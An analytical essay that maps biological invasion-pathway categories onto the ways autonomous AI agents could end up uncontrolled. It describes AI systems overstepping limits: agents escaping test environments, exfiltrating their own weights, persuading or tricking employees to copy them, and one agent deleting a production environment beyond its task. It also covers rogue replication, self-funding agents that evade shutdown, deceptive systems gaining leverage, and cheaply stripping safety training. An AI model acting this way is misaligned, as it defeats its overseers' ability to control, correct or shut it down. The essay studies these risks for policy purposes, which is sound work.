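# Applying invasion pathway categories to the ways autonomous AI agents could end up uncontrolled

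## Biological invasion pathways and uncontrolled AI agents

An invasion pathway is the process by which a species gets from its native range, or from captivity or cultivation, to somewhere new. Biologists categorize these pathways so that governments know what to block. People release some species on purpose, while others escape from cages or gardens, or cross oceans unnoticed in ships' ballast tanks. AI agents, which are language models connected to tools and memory so that they can pursue a task over many steps, might also end up running with nobody in charge of them, and this too could happen by decision or by mistake. How far the biological categories apply to agents depends on how the categories are defined and on what it would mean for an agent to be uncontrolled.

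### Alien species and the routes they take

An alien species is one that people have moved outside its natural range, deliberately or not, whether or not it does harm. In *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*, written for the intergovernmental science panel IPBES, Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023) count more than 37,000 established alien species, meaning those whose populations sustain themselves without further introductions. Only the roughly 3,500 with evidence of damage count as invasive. The invasive share ranges from 6% of alien plants to 22% of alien invertebrates. The large majority of established alien species have no recorded harm, but some could still cause it later, because a species can stay scarce for a long time after it arrives and then spread, for example when a competitor disappears or an animal that can carry its seeds arrives.

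A government can try to keep out harmful species by listing them and having inspectors look for them, but this only works for species on the list. It can also regulate the routes by which species arrive. A rule that makes ships treat their ballast water affects whatever is in the tank, including organisms that no biologist has assessed. Roy and colleagues rate prevention as the most cost-effective option and pathway management as a way to achieve it. Most attempts to eradicate or contain invaders already in the sea or in connected rivers and lakes have failed.

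Essl, Bacher and colleagues, in *Crossing Frontiers in Tackling Pathways of Biological Invasions* (2015), divide an invasion pathway into two components: the vector that carries the organism and the route along which it travels. Their example of a control aimed at a pathway rather than a species is the European Union's response to the citrus longhorned beetle, which maples from China could carry. The EU banned imports of these maples for several years, and exporters had to take measures against contamination. Essl and colleagues recommend combining such rules with work on individual species.

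### Intentional and unintentional introductions

The most basic way to sort species introductions is by intent. The Convention on Biological Diversity's non-binding guiding principles, adopted in *Alien species that threaten ecosystems, habitats or species* (2002), treat an introduction as intentional if people deliberately moved or released the species outside its natural range, and as unintentional otherwise.

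Each kind of introduction has its own principle. For intentional introductions, it is that nobody should introduce a species that is or might become invasive without prior authorisation from the receiving state. The state analyses the risk before deciding, and the burden of proof lies with the proposer unless the state assigns it elsewhere. The authorisation can carry conditions, such as monitoring or containment.

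Nobody applies for permission to introduce a species unintentionally, so states have no application to refuse. They should instead identify the activities that commonly bring species in (including fisheries, shipping, the pet trade and tourism), reduce introductions along those pathways, and give an agency the money and powers to act quickly. The same principle also covers intentional introductions that have since become invasive, so the system for handling accidents also has to handle species that were introduced with a permit.

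Suppose someone deliberately imports a mink for a fur farm and it escapes from its cage. Read literally, the Convention's definition makes this an intentional introduction because the mink was moved deliberately, even though nobody meant it to live in the wild. In *Grasping at the routes of biological invasions*, Philip Hulme and colleagues (2008) found the division into intentional and unintentional introductions too simple for this sort of reason, since intention comes in degrees. They instead proposed six pathways, grouped under three mechanisms of arrival.

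### The six pathways

| Mechanism | Pathway | How the organism arrives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import of a commodity | Release | People put it into the wild on purpose | Fish that people stock in a lake for anglers |
| Import of a commodity | Escape | People import it on purpose and confine it, and it gets out without their intending it | An animal that gets out of a fur farm |
| Import of a commodity | Contaminant | It travels inside or on a good that people want | The citrus longhorned beetle in maples |
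| Arrival of a transport vector | Stowaway | It travels with the means of transport, whatever the cargo | Organisms in ballast water |
| Spread from a neighbouring region | Corridor | It moves along a built link between places that were separate | Red Sea species that enter the Mediterranean through the Suez Canal |
| Spread from a neighbouring region | Unaided | It moves on by its own powers from a region where people introduced it earlier | An introduced bird that flies into the next country |

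Each row of the table describes an outcome that people intended less than the one before. In a release, people want the organism in the wild; in an escape, they want the organism but mean to keep it contained. The importer of a contaminated maple wants only the tree, the owner of a ship with stowaways wants only the voyage, and the people who dug the canal wanted a shipping route. In the last row, someone may have made the relevant decision decades earlier in another country.

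Intention also varies within a single pathway. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Pathways of introduction of invasive alien species, their prioritization and management* (2014), which adopted the six categories and subdivided them, classifies "accidental or irresponsible release" from confinement as escape. The examples include people who dispose of live food outdoors and anglers who use live bait in open water. The angler puts the animal in the water deliberately, but without aiming to start a population. Releases still happen today. Hulme's *Invasion pathways at a crossroad* (2015) gives assisted colonisation as the modern case, in which conservationists move a species somewhere new to help it survive.

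The categories fit real records reasonably well. When the developers of the Convention's version tested it on existing databases, 99% of the entries in the Global Invasive Species Database matched a category directly, as did 79% in the main European database and 81% in the British one, according to Essl and colleagues. The rest needed interpretation. The test doesn't show whether the original entries were right. An alien species in a canal may have arrived with a ship, on its hull or in its ballast water, or it may have swum there, and these are two different pathways. For species that mostly arrive by accident, the exact pathway is usually unknown, and the assessor picks the most likely one afterwards, often from assumptions or from what the species' ecology suggests. Deliberate introductions are easier to document. Many databases don't even consistently record whether an introduction was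 intentional. Among those that Essl and colleagues surveyed, only 20% of the databases for land species and 36% of those for marine species did so.

The last two rows are also disputed. Gilroy and colleagues argued in 2016 that species which disperse naturally, along a corridor or unaided, should count as native to the place they reach. Hulme, Bacher and colleagues replied in *Blurring alien introduction pathways risks losing the focus on invasive species policy* (2017) that this was unworkable and unwise. They disagree about how far back to trace responsibility. On the Convention's view, humans remain responsible for unaided spread because it could not have happened without an earlier human introduction. On Gilroy's view, the animal's own movement ends that responsibility. The same disagreement will arise over software that can copy itself, since somebody always started the first copy.

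### The parts of an AI agent, and who can stop it

A language model does nothing until someone runs it. The model is a file of learned numbers, called weights, and whoever holds that file can run the model and alter it. The agent files are the instructions, memory and settings that turn a general model into a particular agent with its own task and history. The agent acts through tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. It also needs computing power, on a machine that somebody owns. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that operate outside human control, lists much the same components and adds money, because computing power costs something every hour.

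These parts can be on different computers. Many agents keep their files on one company's computer and, for a fee, use a model on another company's servers for each step of reasoning. These agents have no direct access to the model's weights. Other agents run entirely on one machine, using downloaded weights.

Whether an agent rents its model affects what counts as a copy. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on tests of advanced models, counts an agent as self-replicating only if it sets up a complete working replica on other machines, including the weights, the application code and the software environment, without human supervision. An agent that copied only its instructions and memory to a new server and kept renting the same model would be running in two places, but it would not have replicated by that definition.

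Normally several parties can stop an agent, and any one of them is enough:

- The person who started it can end the program.
- The organisation that deployed it can revoke its passwords. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisational boundaries, also lists caps on the number of agents, on their resources and on their total spending.
- The company that hosts the model can refuse the agent's requests.
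- The company that owns the machine can switch it off.

An agent that runs on downloaded weights has no model host that could refuse to serve it. Bollinger and colleagues consider traffic to model hosts the most reliable place for outsiders to detect a stray agent, because the most advanced reasoning passes through a small number of cloud companies. They acknowledge that outsiders see less as agents move onto local machines. If the agent's operator also owns the machine, control of the agent depends on that one person.

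### Three meanings of "uncontrolled"

The International AI Safety Report, which Bollinger and colleagues quote, describes loss of control as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Other writers use the phrase far more loosely. Bollinger and colleagues observe that it technically covers both a chatbot that gets around one of its own safety rules and a superintelligent agent that gathers resources around the world and resists shutdown. They therefore treat loss of control as a matter of degree, which is sensible for a study of detection but doesn't separate conditions that differ in kind.

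Here, an uncontrolled agent means a running agent that no accountable person or organisation can reliably direct or shut down. The word "accountable" is included so that the definition covers agents run by anonymous operators. Someone who starts an agent, hides their identity and keeps the ability to shut it down has some control, but nobody else can use that control or make them use it. People often use "uncontrolled" for three different conditions, none of which implies the others.

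In one sense of "uncontrolled", a model is outside its developer's control because others can hold its weights. This happens when the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, when a thief takes them, or when the model copies them out by itself (self-exfiltration). The model need not be running, and if it is, the new holder may control it. Bollinger and colleagues put theft and self-exfiltration into one threat model, in which an agent gets away from its developer and accumulates resources. The two events look alike to the developer, since the weights have left its control in both. But a thief can use the stolen model, whereas after self-exfiltration there may be no person who holds the weights.

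An agent can also act beyond its permissions. According to *Signals in the Noise*, in December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon's cloud division was given a routine bug to fix, decided that the most efficient solution was to delete the production environment and rebuild it, and caused a 13-hour outage. The agent evidently had the access it needed, but it went beyond the task it was given. Its operators knew which system was responsible and where it was running, so it was not uncontrolled in the sense above.

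Such a case can gradually get worse even if the agent stays where it is. Bollinger and colleagues imagine a defence ministry's logistics system that reroutes supplies based on its own assessments. The ministry comes to depend on it so heavily that overriding it would disrupt operations. This is a way to lose control, but invasion pathway categories don't cover it because the system hasn't moved.

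The last condition is a self-sustaining population of agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this rogue replication, in which one or a few agents become able to copy themselves, secure computing power and evade shutdown, and the resulting population outlives its original task and runs without anyone's authorisation. No single party can then enforce a shutdown, because the copies run on machines with many different owners. This comes closest to what biologists mean by establishment. A person could start it deliberately with a model that anyone may download, so it need not begin with theft or with an agent overstepping its authority.

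Whether an agent is uncontrolled is also separate from whether it has left its developer's systems. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reported in 2026 on "rogue deployments", in which an AI system sets up unauthorised operations inside an AI company. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* traces the possible motive to training that rewards models for solving a problem by any means they can find, including getting more computing power. Such an agent would be uncontrolled, at least until someone found it, even though it was still running in its developer's data centre.

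### METR's rogue replication threat model

METR's rogue replication threat model, from 2024, is an early account of how a population of uncontrolled agents might arise. A threat model describes, step by step, how a harm could happen. In this one, agents first begin to run outside anyone's control, a stage called proliferation. They then acquire computing power, which lets more of them run, and finally resist attempts to shut them down.

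*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter that draws on METR's work, lists the abilities involved: earning money, obtaining computing resources, installing and maintaining copies, and adapting to obstacles and security measures. Some of these reinforce each other, since money buys computing power and more copies can earn more money. Grey and Segerie also argue that selection will act on copies that differ from one another, so those that hide better or earn more will displace the rest, whether or not anyone designed them to. This argument requires variation that copies pass on. Because software copies are identical by default, it depends on agents that alter their own files or retrain their own weights.

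METR's earlier framework, from July 2023, covered the ability of agents to gather resources, copy themselves and cope with new difficulties, which it called "autonomous replication and adaptation". METR was asking whether an agent could keep going once it was out of its developer's control. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) notes that the framework did not require a model to be able to steal its own weights or otherwise break out of that control.

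Later tests restored the breakout step. RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks published by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues in 2025, divides replication into four domains: obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, replicating onto new computers, and persisting there for long periods. The five models tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, but they succeeded on many of the components. Models have improved a great deal since. In June 2026 Bollinger and colleagues judged that no system had yet fully demonstrated the capabilities for escaping and accumulating resources, but that the gap was narrowing rapidly. Experts' assessments of a loss of control within several years ranged from implausible to a serious possibility.

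An agent's route out of control determines whether it must be able to exfiltrate its weights. If the developer has published the weights, a person can download them for the agent. If the agent rents its model from a host, the weights stay where they are, and the agent instead has to keep its access and its funds. Only an agent that starts behind a developer's security and needs to take its own weights along has to perform every step on RepliBench's list. How capable an agent must be to pose a danger therefore depends on the route, and a reassuring test result for one route may be weak evidence about another.

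Biologists' categories for invasion pathways might help with METR's first step, proliferation. Their main distinction is between deliberate release, such as stocking fish, and accidental spread, such as mink escaping. It is an open question whether the same distinction separates the open publication of agentic models from unintended spread from tests and deployments. If it does, deliberate release might call for licensing and liability, and accidental spread for containment and rules about vectors. If it doesn't, a law based on it would miss some of the agents it was meant to cover.

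## Matching the pathway categories to AI agents

To classify how a mink got into the countryside, a biologist has to know what counts as the organism, as captivity and as the wild. The answers are obvious for mink, but all three are open to argument for an AI agent, so the same event can fall into different categories depending on which answers one picks.

### What counts as the organism

Biologists count seeds as introductions, and the weights are the obvious equivalent for AI agents, since AI companies guard them closely. In *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, asked whether a model could "steal" itself, meaning its weights. But unlike a seed, which will grow if it falls on damp soil, a weights file does nothing until a person or another agent loads it onto suitable hardware and gives it a task.

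The agent files are also a candidate, because researchers who describe AI in evolutionary terms usually include them in what one generation passes to the next. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) matches heritable characteristics in biology with inherited "model or agent configurations". Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list prompts, memories, tools and adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model) among the things that can persist from one agent to its successors. If an agent rents its model from a host, only these files distinguish it from other customers' agents.

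The last of the three is the running instance, the program at work on a particular machine. It is the part that acts, spends money and can be shut down. People who don't settle on one of the three can easily misunderstand each other. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* recounts how an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A running agent had escaped, but a commenter on *But have the weights left the server* saw no sign that OpenAI had lost any weights and called a request for information about them a non-sequitur.

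The running agent is the best match for the organism, and its weights and agent files are what it passes on to its copies. This fits the definition of an uncontrolled agent as something that runs. Under this matching, weights on a download page are not yet an organism in the wild.

### Captivity and the wild

Leike's post offers a usable test of captivity, under which you control a model as long as you can shut it off, limit who uses it, move it to other machines or erase it. Leike suggested a rule of thumb for the near future, which is to check whether the model runs on your own servers, because the administrators of other servers may not answer or may refuse to help.

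For agents, "you" in the test has to mean any accountable person or organisation, not just the developer. An agent is then in captivity if somebody has power over it, even if no wall surrounds it. The biological category doesn't require strict confinement either. *Escape from Confinement*, a Convention on Biological Diversity factsheet on garden plants, covers escapes from "confined or controlled environments", and the Convention also counts farm animals that people keep under only limited control. A lupin in an unfenced flower bed is in captivity because the gardener can dig it up. Similarly, an agent that books flights and answers emails is acting far beyond its own machine, but it hasn't escaped as long as its operator can end the program.

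The wild is harder to identify for AI agents, because every computer has an owner. A mink can live on a riverbank that nobody manages, but an uncontrolled agent is always on somebody's property. The owner could remove it but hasn't noticed it or can't tell it from a paying customer. "In the wild" therefore describes an agent's relationship to the people around it, and an agent can go wild without moving. If an agent pays its own bills and the only person with its password dies, the agent has gone from captivity to the wild on the same server, at least until the server's owner intervenes.

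### The six categories applied

With these choices made, each of the six pathways has a candidate.

| Pathway | Case for AI agents | What people wanted | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Someone launches an agent to run with no operator | An agent that runs by itself | Good |
| Escape | An agent gets out of a test environment | The agent, under control | Good, but an escape can be partial |
| Contaminant | Hostile instructions arrive inside a software package that developers want | The package | Loose: usually only the instructions travel |
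| Stowaway | Something spreads through shared infrastructure, whatever its content | The infrastructure | Loose: hard to separate from contaminants |
| Corridor | Agents or instructions cross a link that someone built between agent platforms | The link | Good where the platforms were separate before |
| Unaided | Agents that are already loose set up further copies | Nothing new, since the decision came earlier | Good |

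Release has at least one real example. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes Spore.fun, an arena that Marvin Tong of the Phala Network developed so that AI agents could compete and reproduce. Each agent has a tradable token and can produce two children when the total valuation of its tokens reaches a threshold, which was 500,000 at the time. If the valuation falls below a certain level, the agent "dies" and its parent receives what remains in its wallet. Because the aim was a self-sustaining system, the launch is comparable to stocking a lake with fish. People still had some influence, however, because token holders vote on what the children will be like.

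*What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* describes a thought experiment that comes closer to a pure case. An engineer gives an agent $50 and a wallet, sets it to do freelance programming jobs, and walks away. The first job pays $40 and costs $30 in model fees, so the agent can keep running. This is a release if the engineer meant the agent to live by itself, but if the engineer merely lost interest, the Convention's wording about "irresponsible release" from confinement would make it an escape, as it does for pet terrapins that bored owners put in ponds. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, and no one could tell from the server logs which it was.

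The escape category fits well where a keeper meant to contain the agent. But unlike a caged mink, an agent can get out partway. It may set up accounts and programs on outside machines while the weights that produce all its reasoning stay on the developer's servers. The developer can stop such an agent by cutting off the model, provided that someone notices.

The contaminant category fits less well, because the package normally carries only text, and the agent that reads it is already there. The text is closer to a parasite infecting a host than to a beetle carried in a maple. If the text makes the agent obey an anonymous attacker, the agent counts as uncontrolled because its controller is not accountable. The category fits literally only when an agent is defined by small text files, since a package can then carry everything except the model.

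Biologists look for contaminants on the goods being shipped, such as maples, and for stowaways on the ship itself. Similarly, when an attacker hides instructions in one popular software package, developers can find them by checking that package. If the attacker instead gets into a build server, a machine that turns source code into finished programs, every program that passes through may pick up the same addition, and checking the source code of any one of them won't reveal it. But a contaminated package can also corrupt the build server, which then contaminates other packages. Beetles on maples don't contaminate a ship's ballast water in this way, so biologists can separate the two categories more easily than software investigators can.

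Hulme and colleagues describe a corridor as infrastructure without which the spread would not be possible. For AI agents, the corridor is a new permission between systems that could not affect each other before, for example when a company lets its customer-service agent exchange messages with a supplier's ordering agent. The internet can't count as the corridor, because every case would then belong in this row.

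Essl and colleagues treat unaided spread as an addition to the other five categories, because it describes what a species does after people have introduced it. Self-copying by uncontrolled agents likewise happens after the first agent gets loose. The distinction between release and escape therefore applies to that first agent, and an investigator who finds a later copy has to trace it back to the original. Rana and Singh propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records of prompts, memories, adapters and model merges. These records would make tracing easier than it usually is for introduced beetles, but investigators could not rely on getting them from an anonymous operator.

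### Open-weight publication and the garden trade

AI developers call putting weights online a "release", but the word means something different in biology. As *Beyond Release* (2025) explains, developers use it for making something available, which is separate from whether people can actually get access to it and use it. A biologist means that the organism is at large. Putting weights online is more like a garden centre putting a plant on its shelves, which makes the plant available without introducing it into the wild.

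Publishers of weights do want copies to spread, but their stated purposes don't include agents that nobody runs. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* summarises an open letter in favour of open weights that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, shared in July 2026. The letter argues on economic grounds that open weights give businesses more access to AI, benefit innovation, and expose AI providers to more competition. It doesn't suggest that every model should be open. A business that lost control of an agent would regard the loss as a fault in the product.

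Publishing a model's weights looks more like the start of a longer sequence. Many people download the weights, and some of them build and maintain agents. Eventually one of the agents gets away from its owner, which is an escape, or an owner deliberately launches one with no operator, which is a release. In both cases, the downloader took the last step.

This is how the garden trade works. The Convention lists horticulture under escape, together with pets and aquarium species, and its factsheet gives garden lupins as the example. *How do gardeners define 'invasive'?* (Jones, Culham and colleagues, 2023) describes ornamental horticulture as a main pathway for invasive species worldwide, and gardeners as important actors for that reason. According to the GB Non-Native Species Secretariat's action plan for the trade, horticulture has brought more species into Britain than any other pathway.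 Most of them cause no trouble, but there are so many that horticulture probably accounts for about 40% of the roughly 200 non-native species with known negative impacts in Britain.

The Secretariat also expects that climate change will turn some garden plants that are now benign into invaders. Similarly, a model with published weights that made a feeble agent in its first year may make a capable one later, even though the weights stay the same, because people attach better tools to it and hardware gets cheaper. A nursery can stop selling a plant, but when a publisher takes down a model's download page, that doesn't remove existing copies, and anyone who has one can upload it again.

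*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* discusses the AI counterparts of the gardeners, the individuals and organisations outside the leading labs that build powerful systems on open models. The post rates the risk that they lose control as at least as severe as the risk inside the labs, and far harder to reduce. A lab is one place with a security team, but nobody has a full list of who downloads open models or knows how carefully they work.

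The comparison with gardens overstates the risk of escape in one way and understates it in another. A neglected plant can escape because its seeds blow over the fence, but neglected weights do nothing until somebody builds and starts an agent. However, downloaders can change what they receive far more easily than gardeners can. Some nurseries sell sterile varieties, which a customer can't readily make fertile again. The equivalent precaution in a model is the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. According to *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (Aguirre, 2025), users produced "uncensored" versions of Meta's Llama models shortly after each release, and doing so for Llama 2 cost about $200 in server fees.

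### The view that published weights have already left control

Leike's post seems to refute the garden comparison. Leike wrote that self-exfiltration matters mostly for proprietary models, since open ones are "already exfiltrated with their release". On this view, an open model has no containment left to escape. Leike adds that exfiltration is probably impossible to reverse, because copies and backups are so easy to make and so hard to find.

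Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, starts with the outcome and reaches a similar conclusion. His subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means autonomous systems that do most tasks as well as a human expert. An AGI's weights could get out through publication, theft, a leak or self-exfiltration. In every case, Aguirre argues, they would then spread widely, because software is easy to copy and this software would be useful. Someone would remove the guardrails, and an AGI without them could acquire resources and defend itself. He compares such a system to cane toads, zebra mussels and kudzu, which people introduced "either deliberately or accidentally". These examples support his argument more than he points out, because the species arrived by different pathways and this made no difference to how hard they were to remove. People released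 cane toads on purpose to eat pests, zebra mussels travelled in ballast water, and gardeners planted kudzu as an ornamental.

Leike is right that the developer can't take the model down, move it or delete it after publication. But Leike's test also applies to whoever runs a downloaded copy, and most downloaders pass it because the agent runs on their machine and they can delete it. The sentence about open models therefore shows that the developer has permanently lost control of the weights. It doesn't show that any agent is running without control, and Leike was not trying to show that.

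Aguirre's argument is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on every downloader being careless. Suppose that 100,000 people run agents on a published model, that each has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of permanently losing control of one, and that their lapses are independent. The chance that all of them keep control is (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one agent gets loose is about 63%. With a million such people, it exceeds 99.99%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a sufficiently dangerous model may remain a concern even if downloaders are very careful on average. This is an example of propagule pressure, where many introductions add up to a substantial risk even though each is unlikely to matter.

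A single stray agent is still far from an established population, and how long it could last depends on what it can do. Which of the two readings fits better therefore depends on the model's capability. If the model makes clumsy agents, the outcome depends almost entirely on what the downloader does, and publishing the model is like selling lupins. But if the model could reliably keep itself funded and hidden, the publisher can foresee that somebody will set it free, and the difference between selling it and setting it free matters little in practice. *The Next Ecology*, a post from August 2026, judges that the open-weight model Kimi3 already outperforms people by enough to be a threat of this kind.

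Whether publishing an agent counts as a "release" also depends on what the developer publishes. Weights alone fit the category least. If a developer published weights together with agent files that tell the agent to start on its own, pay for its own server and make copies of itself, downloaders would have little left to decide, and "release" would be the accurate category.

### Stolen weights

Theft fits the literal definition of an escape, because the weights leave the place where their keeper held them and the keeper didn't intend it. But a thief takes a model to use it, so the model only passes from one keeper to another. Ecologists wouldn't record an introduction if someone stole a parrot and kept it in a different cage. A pathway begins only if the thief later loses the parrot or frees it, and it starts from where the thief kept the bird.

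Stolen weights can follow the same course. A thief might publish them, which would spread them as the garden trade spreads plants, but without the original developer's consent. The thief might also run an agent that escapes, or launch one with no operator. Theft itself belongs in none of the six rows because it transfers the weights from one keeper to another.

A stolen agent's new keeper is not accountable to anyone, so the agent is uncontrolled in the sense of this comparison as soon as the thief runs it, even if it obeys the thief perfectly. The biological categories record when an organism leaves human keeping, but none of them covers a change from a responsible keeper to an irresponsible one, which also matters for agents.

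### Where agents differ from organisms

An escaped mink leaves an empty cage, which the farmer notices, but an agent that escapes by being copied leaves the original in place. The developer may therefore discover the loss only when the copy does something conspicuous elsewhere. The same agent can also be contained and uncontrolled at once, and catching one copy doesn't show that the escape is over unless one knows how many copies exist.

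Like mink, agents can look for a way out. A fence that holds one mink will generally hold the next, but an agent may also be able to get people to help it. Leike lists three ways a model might get its weights out: persuading an employee to copy them, tricking an employee into doing so, or exploiting weaknesses in the software that runs it. Persuasion complicates the classification, because the six categories rank cases by what people intended, and an employee whom a model has persuaded did intend to copy the file. An outsider may also have instructed the model to leave, in which case the event is closer to a theft, carried out by the stolen model itself.

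Whether agents want to get out is a separate question. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that current systems want nothing beyond their programming and would stay idle forever if nobody asked them anything. Leike also distinguishes the ability to get out from the choice to use it. This matters less for the pathway than one might expect, because an agent with an ordinary task may leave its test environment to get the answer or more computing power.

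AI agents also have no native range. Many invasive species are unremarkable in theirs, where predators and diseases keep their numbers down, and biologists sometimes import one of these natural enemies to control an invader. Agents come from no ecosystem that held them in check, so there is no such enemy to import. They don't arrive in a particular country either, so it is unclear which state would be the "receiving state" that should authorise introductions under the Convention.

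The last difference favours the people trying to stop uncontrolled agents. An invasive plant gets sunlight for free, but an agent needs hardware that belongs to someone, and that hardware can be expensive. *The Next Ecology* estimates that a frontier model needs a cluster of processors costing about a million dollars, and concludes that self-exfiltration isn't really viable for such models at present. Open weights remove the need to steal the model, but the hardware still costs money. Leike expected that a model which did get out would fall behind newer ones, because it could hardly compete with the labs at making better models. It might instead find a niche, possibly a criminal one, that paid its cloud bills.

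### Breeders and ecosystems

A 2026 exchange in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* focused more on what happens to AI systems over generations than on how the first one leaves human control. It is still relevant to the distinction between release and escape because both sides had to say when AI is no longer under human control.

In a 2023 paper, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will favour selfish AI systems. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, selection occurs whenever individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit those differences. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding also meets these conditions and has produced many docile animals, so the outcome depends on who selects. They use the usual biological criterion for domestication, that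 people control reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Animals that regain control of their own breeding have gone feral, and so would AI systems that copied themselves without human supervision.

An AI system can be domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense and still be unsafe. They give the example of military AI that its designers select for lethality. A system that leaves human control also does not necessarily fall under blind selection, because a sufficiently intelligent one might plan its own development.

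Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, two theoretical biologists and an AI researcher, made nearly the same distinction in *Evolvable AI* (2026). The abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. One of their ecosystem examples is Tierra, a digital world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that Tierra has produced parasites, and parasites of parasites, though safely inside a sandbox.

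Müller and his co-authors disagree with Boudry and Friederich about where today's AI stands, and open weights are one of the test cases. Müller and his co-authors object that Boudry and Friederich assume central control over copying. Where anyone can copy and modify a model, many different people shape which versions flourish, and this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly notes that the choices of developers, consumers and regulators affect which models people copy and which they ban, much as evolutionary forces affect an organism's survival. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced the old crop varieties and dog breeds without any central plan, and their differing tastes pulled the animals in different directions. If criminals select models for fraud, he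 argues, the harm comes from what the criminals want, not from blind evolution.

Boudry's argument is more convincing for ordinary downloads, where a person decides each time what to copy and why. It fits Spore.fun less well. Token holders there vote on the children's traits, which is breeding, but a market price that nobody in particular sets determines when an agent may reproduce and when it dies. Boudry and Friederich argue that consumers' preferences make market selection far from blind. That is plausible for a product people use, but less so for a speculative token, whose price may rise because an agent is good at attracting attention to it.

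Another objection, from Müller and his co-authors, is that farmers bred animals for milk or wool, which didn't reduce the farmers' advantage in intelligence, whereas people will breed AI for intelligence itself. Boudry points to chess programs, which have far surpassed the best players without becoming any harder to control. The example is weak evidence because a chess program has no tools and nothing to do outside its board.

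Boudry then published a shorter version as a commentary in the journal. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers can judge complex systems only by their visible behaviour, and such testing is poor at finding rare catastrophic failures. Systems that deceive people could gain leverage over them, and with it new abilities, including replication with heritable variation. That would make it possible to move from breeder to ecosystem. Boudry replied that breeders worked from visible traits for millennia without knowing any genetics. This is true, but it doesn't address the point about rare failures. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. A grower who breeds a poisonous potato can stop planting it, but that works only if the potato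 hasn't copied itself elsewhere in the meantime.

The two positions have different consequences for classifying pathways. Boudry thinks that some AI will probably go feral one day, "either through accidental releases in the wild, or deliberately by malicious actors". Both routes lead to the same condition, so distinguishing release from escape helps a government decide whom to watch and whom to blame, but it is little help in predicting how dangerous the result will be. Published models whose users choose what to copy remain domesticated, which supports the garden-trade reading. Boudry backs a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which would apply to the first row of the table but not to ordinary publication.

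In Müller's account, control can be lost gradually, without any release or escape, as users, platforms and markets take over selecting which AI systems are kept. No row of the table describes this. His group proposes a correspondingly broad remedy. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want "absolute and complete" central human control over the reproduction of AI systems. Such a rule seems hard to reconcile with open weights, whatever the publisher intended, because anyone who holds the weights can copy them.

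In a later letter to the journal, Rana and Singh wanted a way to measure when a breeder setting has become an ecosystem. They would check a system for five properties: whether it can create new instances autonomously, whether its prompts, memories or tools persist in later instances, whether it has some means of variation, whether anything selects among the variants, and whether it has access to the outside world through means such as browsers or cloud resources. The list doesn't include an agent's origin, so a released agent, an escaped one and one still under its owner's control would all get the same score if they had the same properties.

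The two sides also disagreed about whether anyone can know the routes in advance, as all pathway management assumes. The original paper had warned of a "Wuhan moment" for AI. Boudry objected that the COVID virus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in the wild, while today's AI has no such history. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that people knew all conceivable routes to new animal-borne diseases before the pandemic and could have restricted them through stricter regulation. Boudry doubts that anyone could have listed them all, and expects feral AI to be as hard to predict. He is probably right that nobody can say which agents will cause trouble, but a rule about a pathway, such as ballast water, doesn't require that knowledge. Such a rule doesn't block routes that nobody has thought of, however, and an agent that can search for ways out is more likely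 to find one than a mussel in ballast water is.

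## What records of released and escaped species show

Separate rules for release and escape are easier to justify if the two routes lead to different results. Biologists have kept lists of alien species long enough to check, at least roughly, whether they do.

When Hulme and colleagues proposed the six pathways in 2008, they applied them to more than 400 species in a global database and to lists of alien species from European regions. The balance between release and escape depended heavily on the kind of organism. In Scotland, people had released 7 alien plant species, while 186 had escaped. Releases were more common among mammals in Europe, with 71 released species and 20 escaped ones. People mostly want foreign plants in gardens and fields, but they wanted many of the mammals to live in the countryside, often to hunt them.

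More fish than mammals escaped. *A Global Account of Established Non‐Native Fish Species* (Haubrock, Novello and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,535 species and attributes 379 to escape, 136 to corridors, 107 to release and 14 to travel as contaminants or stowaways. The pathway counts cover fewer than half of the species because many have no recorded pathway. Freshwater fish came mainly through the aquarium trade and fish farming, and marine fish mainly through corridors such as the Suez Canal.

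Most of the species that Hulme and colleagues examined had only one recorded pathway. *Non-Native Flora of the Mediterranean Lesvos Island (East Aegean, Greece)* lists 300 pathways for 187 alien plants, and 52% of the plants had more than one, so a rule that blocks a single pathway would not keep those plants out. People had introduced 93% of the plants deliberately and 24% unintentionally, which means at least 17% arrived both ways. The difference between the two studies may come partly from how finely each one divides the pathways.

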